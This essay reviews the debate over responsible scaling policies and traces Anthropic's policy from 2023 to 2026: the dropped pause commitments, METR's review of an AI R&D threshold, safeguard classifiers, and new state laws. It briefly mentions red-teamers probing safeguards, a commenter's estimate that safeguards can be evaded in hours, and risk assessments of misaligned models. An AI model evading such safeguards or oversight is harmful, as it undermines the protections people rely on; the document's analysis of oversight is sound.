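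The charge fits some company leaders better. A commenter on the post recalled a US Senate hearing in May 2023, where a senator quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The senator then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When another witness pointed out that he had not named his worst fear, Altman spoke of causing "significant harm to the world" but did not mention extinction.

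The campaigners were not always careful either. Control AI writes that the major AI companies admitted a 10–25% chance of AGI wiping out humanity. The commenter who described the Senate hearing traced that range to Amodei alone, who implied it in a podcast without making clear what period or outcome it covered.

### A strong ideal and a weak policy

Like Campos, Habryka complained that supporters were defending an ideal RSP. He thought people were confusing ARC Evals' "platonic ideal" with Anthropic's document, which in his view had no real binding force.

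This criticism was too harsh on the ASL-3 rules, which had a definite trigger. But a well-funded company could hope to meet their security requirements. The conditions that might force a years-long stop belonged to ASL-4, which was still undefined, and Habryka and Greenblatt both called Anthropic's promise to define it an IOU.

Greenblatt thought the IOU was probably acceptable. He gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would write tests and specific protections for ASL-4 within two years, provided no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed with the number but worried about the other 40%. In that case, the policy would have won Anthropic the support of safety researchers and reduced the pressure on the company, but Anthropic would never have written the important part.

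Greenblatt suggested withholding full endorsement until Anthropic delivered. Habryka doubted that his endorsement would carry much weight by then. He said AI companies already employed most people working on AI safety, whose careers would increasingly depend on getting along with the companies. Greenblatt was more hopeful that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, ARC Evals and the company's staff would hold it to account.

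Defenders also argued that the critics could not have written a much better policy, because nobody knew which tests and protections would be enough. Critics replied that this uncertainty was a good reason not to recommend RSPs to governments as a plan.

### Where the two sides part

The defenders and the pause advocates disagree about whether companies would tighten their policies. Hubinger counted it as an advantage that the strictest conditions applied only to future models, because companies give up future profits more readily than present ones. By the same reasoning, companies will be less willing to stop once those models exist, because stopping will then mean giving up present profits. Barnes was relying on outside pressure to overcome this. Habryka also thought that the harder a policy is to change, the less a company will dare to put in it. Greenblatt thought it mostly good that a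 published policy makes it harder to lower safety standards, and suggested that companies mark some sections as tentative.

The two sides also disagree about how these policies affect legislation. Hubinger cited research finding that US presidents tend to gain influence when they get a bill through Congress, and inferred that a small early success makes larger ones easier. He added that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies follow a safety standard and the rest are reckless. Leahy expected the opposite, telling the Guardian that the main purpose of responsible scaling was to let politicians go home and say they had done something. Karnofsky answered that politicians would treat the industry's policies as a minimum if the public wanted strict rules, and that otherwise the policies would be better than nothing. His answer doesn't cover the case in which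 politicians are undecided and a voluntary scheme gives them a reason to wait.

Barnes and Wiblin later disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to carry out some safety evaluations. The governor vetoed it. Barnes thought the lack of any precedent for such evaluations had helped the bill's opponents, and that the bill would have been easier to pass if a company had already done them at a known cost. RSPs are supposed to lead to law by setting such precedents. Wiblin thought the final draft required only the bare minimum and failed because rich, well-connected companies campaigned against it. If he is right, precedents will not help much while companies oppose the law.

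Finally, the two sides disagreed about whether a general halt was attainable. Christiano thought a lasting global pause that also covered chip production would reduce the risk more than RSPs would, but he did not expect one without much clearer evidence of danger. He thought a pause in the West alone might even backfire, as chips accumulated and development moved to countries with laxer rules. Leahy and Alfour thought safety researchers were making a halt infeasible by treating it as infeasible. "YOU ARE the Overton window", they wrote, meaning the range of policies that people will take seriously.

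Public opinion gave the pause advocates some support. In a YouGov poll for Control AI that October, 60% of respondents in Britain endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. But a commenter on Karnofsky's post said that a pause of more than ten years would probably mean dismantling companies like Nvidia, with heavy job losses and a large fall in the stock market, and doubted that the public would accept this.

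## How the policies fared from 2024 to 2026

By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's policy has the longest record, so it is the best test of the defenders' hope that companies would tighten their commitments over time.

### From version 2.0 to ASL-3

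Version 2.0, of October 2024, removed many of the first policy's specific requirements. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes. Anthropic no longer had to run a fixed set of tests and instead had to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous ability. It lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams rush. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin, arguing that nobody could yet predict abilities well enough to set one. If a model passed the autonomy tasks, Anthropic would test it further instead of moving it to ASL-3. The company added a new threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

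Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully followed version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design its tests in one area around the sixfold margin. These lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but it responded to the late tests and the missing margin by relaxing the rules.

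The second version also widened the escape clause, which Anthropic had originally reserved for an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

In March 2025, Anthropic used version 2.1 of its policy to drop the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Habryka and Greenblatt had argued about this promise in 2023. Greenblatt gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would write the ASL-4 rules within two years if no model reached ASL-3 first. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections after 20 months, so his forecast was never properly tested. Habryka's worry proved sound, because Anthropic later abandoned the ASL-4 standards without ever clearly defining them.

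The defenders can point to that activation, in May 2025, as a success. Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits it with a level of protection that the company would not otherwise have reached. Engineers had to build the classifiers into every product, other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked, and partners that served the models had to run the same filters. The published goal gave them all a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort.

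A critic who commented on his post doubted that the classifiers achieved much. He estimated that someone could get around any company's safeguards with about ten hours' work, a trivial delay for anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. He said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

The record on security is more mixed. In the same month as the activation, version 2.2 of the policy stopped requiring Anthropic to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them. That may be right, but Anthropic lowered the requirement just as it was about to take effect.

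### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was approaching thresholds that would have much more burdensome consequences if crossed. One of them, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer contained the threshold.

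Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 removed this language. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft of model weights by states, for example, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding public goals for safety work. Every three to six months, it is also due to produce a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why the company is continuing.

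| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic judges a model | Fixed tests | An argument that the model is far from a threshold | Risk Reports |
| If protections are not ready | Pause | Pause | Explain the risk and the reasons for continuing |
| Effect of competitors | Looser rules in an extreme emergency | Looser rules if a rival lacks equivalent protections | Stricter rules if rivals are careful or far behind |
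| Numerical limit on risk | None | None | None |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. The earlier escape clause let Anthropic relax strict requirements if others were careless, whereas the new policy tightens looser requirements if others are careful. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor.

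Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pressing for it since February 2025. He thought it would achieve little if Anthropic stopped alone, because some companies close behind would see an opportunity. He did not believe Anthropic could secure its weights against state-backed thieves in the roughly two years its leaders thought they might have, unless it paused, possibly for years.

He also thought the old rules were distorting the company's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, so staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but his account supports the critics' warning in 2023 that a company with billions of dollars at stake would find ways to pass its own tests. Anthropic relieved the pressure by removing the requirement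 to pause or slow down, though it could instead have kept the requirement and let outsiders judge whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Karnofsky's other reason was that the evidence often doesn't establish whether risk is low or high. Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, because a novice using the models might still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

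This is a serious problem for the original idea. ARC Evals had hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could agree on a test and act on the result, but in practice they also had to agree on what the result meant. The escape clause had the same weakness. A developer using it was supposed to announce that catastrophic risks were immediate, and nobody can honestly announce that when the evidence is ambiguous.

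### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of the policies when he helped design them. He wanted them to push companies to improve their protections, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. This fits his 2023 view that RSPs were a compromise on the way to regulation. But part of their appeal then was that companies would agree to stop if particular dangers appeared, and Anthropic's policy committed it to doing so. He accepts that people easily got the impression that this was a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

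The critic in the comments wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Some told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not secure its models against states. They dismissed his prediction that the company would change this requirement before it had to meet it. He called the rewrite a "meaningful breaking of a promise", but exempted Karnofsky, whom he had found consistent. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the rewrite did not violate the policy's terms. The critic was objecting to what Anthropic's staff had led people to expect, and Karnofsky largely concedes that point.

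Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company. But they thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

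### A threshold crossed without a pause

The new policy faced a hard test within nine months. Its highest threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI capability improvements that is plausibly due to automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold instead.

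Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR reviewed the relevant section with access to a private version and calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

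On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner found nothing newer than the August report on the policy page, so version 3.4 was apparently still the current policy.

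Under the current policy, crossing the threshold calls for ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, systematic checks on how the models behave, and Risk Reports with outside review, but not a pause, which the old policy might have required. Williams and Freund trace the new threshold to the old AI R&D-5, which by Karnofsky's account would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down unless it could protect its weights from states. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February and might have used the escape clause. Still, Anthropic removed a demanding obligation less than a year before it might have applied.

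The episode also shows how much outside scrutiny has progressed since 2025, when Barnes said that METR had done nothing she would call meaningful oversight. METR could now examine private data, disagree in public and disclose that the company had made redactions. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has METR's conclusions without much of the evidence for them.

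Roadmap goals seem to have had some effect. Anthropic pays hundreds of outsiders to look for ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards, and one goal was to build an internal method that worked at least as well. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system in October, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results, although Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself.

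Soon after the flotation, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped create it.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei published an essay defending Anthropic's record. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to help improve later models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

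So Anthropic slowed down voluntarily, at some commercial cost, after removing the rule that might have required it to. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Pause advocates can reply that the company chose the length of the delay and can end it whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

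### Risk-management standards

SaferAI, Campos's organisation, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use would have scored only 52%, so most of the top-scoring company's shortfall was in areas where no company was doing well.

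SaferAI chose the grading criteria, which reward the approach Campos had advocated since 2023, so low grades partly reflect his existing criticism. The grades also cover only what companies wrote down, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. The study first appeared in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, and mainly concerns the older generation of policies. The finding on risk tolerance depends least on SaferAI's judgement, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a figure.

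There is still no published limit against which to compare Anthropic's conclusions about risk. The company said version 2.0 of its policy drew on risk management practices from other high-consequence industries, and its Risk Reports do bring it closer to those practices in some ways. Anthropic must explain how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess, describe how each could come about, and estimate the risk that remains after its protections. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August breaks the danger from misaligned models into eight claims, much as Campos would break a route to harm into steps. But the headings express the conclusions in words such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

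In one respect the policy has moved away from Campos's position. The old version referred to acceptable levels of risk, though it did not define them. In the new one, Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. That makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has taken too much risk, since it can justify a higher risk by claiming a larger benefit.

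Karnofsky rejects Campos's principle of deriving protections from an acceptable level of risk. He thinks that this produces goals nobody can meet, and that staff do more when a goal is ambitious but achievable, as a runner may finish faster by chasing a personal best than a world record. The work on classifiers provides some evidence for this. But a company can use achievable goals to direct its staff and a separate limit on risk to decide whether to proceed. The remaining risk may still be intolerable even if the company meets every goal on its roadmap.

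The disagreement is sharper when the evidence is ambiguous. If nobody can tell whether a risk is low, Campos would hold the developer back, because the developer has not shown that the risk is below the limit. Anthropic similarly recommends that developers across the industry present a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, but it does not commit to stopping if it cannot present one itself.

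### From voluntary policies to law

On regulation, the defenders' prediction came partly true. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks and incident reports. Anthropic counts these laws and the European Union's code of practice among its policy's successes, because the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform them.

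Neither state sets a risk tolerance. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but like Anthropic's first policy, it sets no limit on how likely such an incident can be. The state can fine a developer for not following its framework, but the developer chooses its own thresholds and protections, and the law doesn't require them to be strict.

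The European code comes closest of the three to what Campos and Hubinger wanted. Its signatories must define criteria for deciding whether each serious risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and proceed with developing or releasing a model only if the risks meet those criteria. But the companies write the criteria, which can be levels of capability instead of probabilities of harm. Signing is also voluntary, although the code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

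Karnofsky concluded that much of the most promising regulation consisted of requiring companies to have something like an RSP, but that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause in particular circumstances. The European code is a partial exception. He also found that policymakers cared a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, and were much more willing to require what companies already did. That supports Barnes's belief in precedents. It also means that voluntary policies are unlikely to lead to a legal duty to pause if no company will commit to pausing voluntarily.

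Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so it can rewrite its RSP without changing what it has promised regulators. Williams and Freund argued in March that if competition kept Anthropic from binding itself, the company should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. By November it was doing more to promote such rules. Amodei's essay proposed federal legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic has also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

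The writer Zvi Mowshowitz supported leaving states free to go further, and agreed that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with safety law. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considered the standard Anthropic was setting for the industry "woefully inadequate". He thought Anthropic's attempt to lead by example was also drawing other companies into a race to superintelligence.
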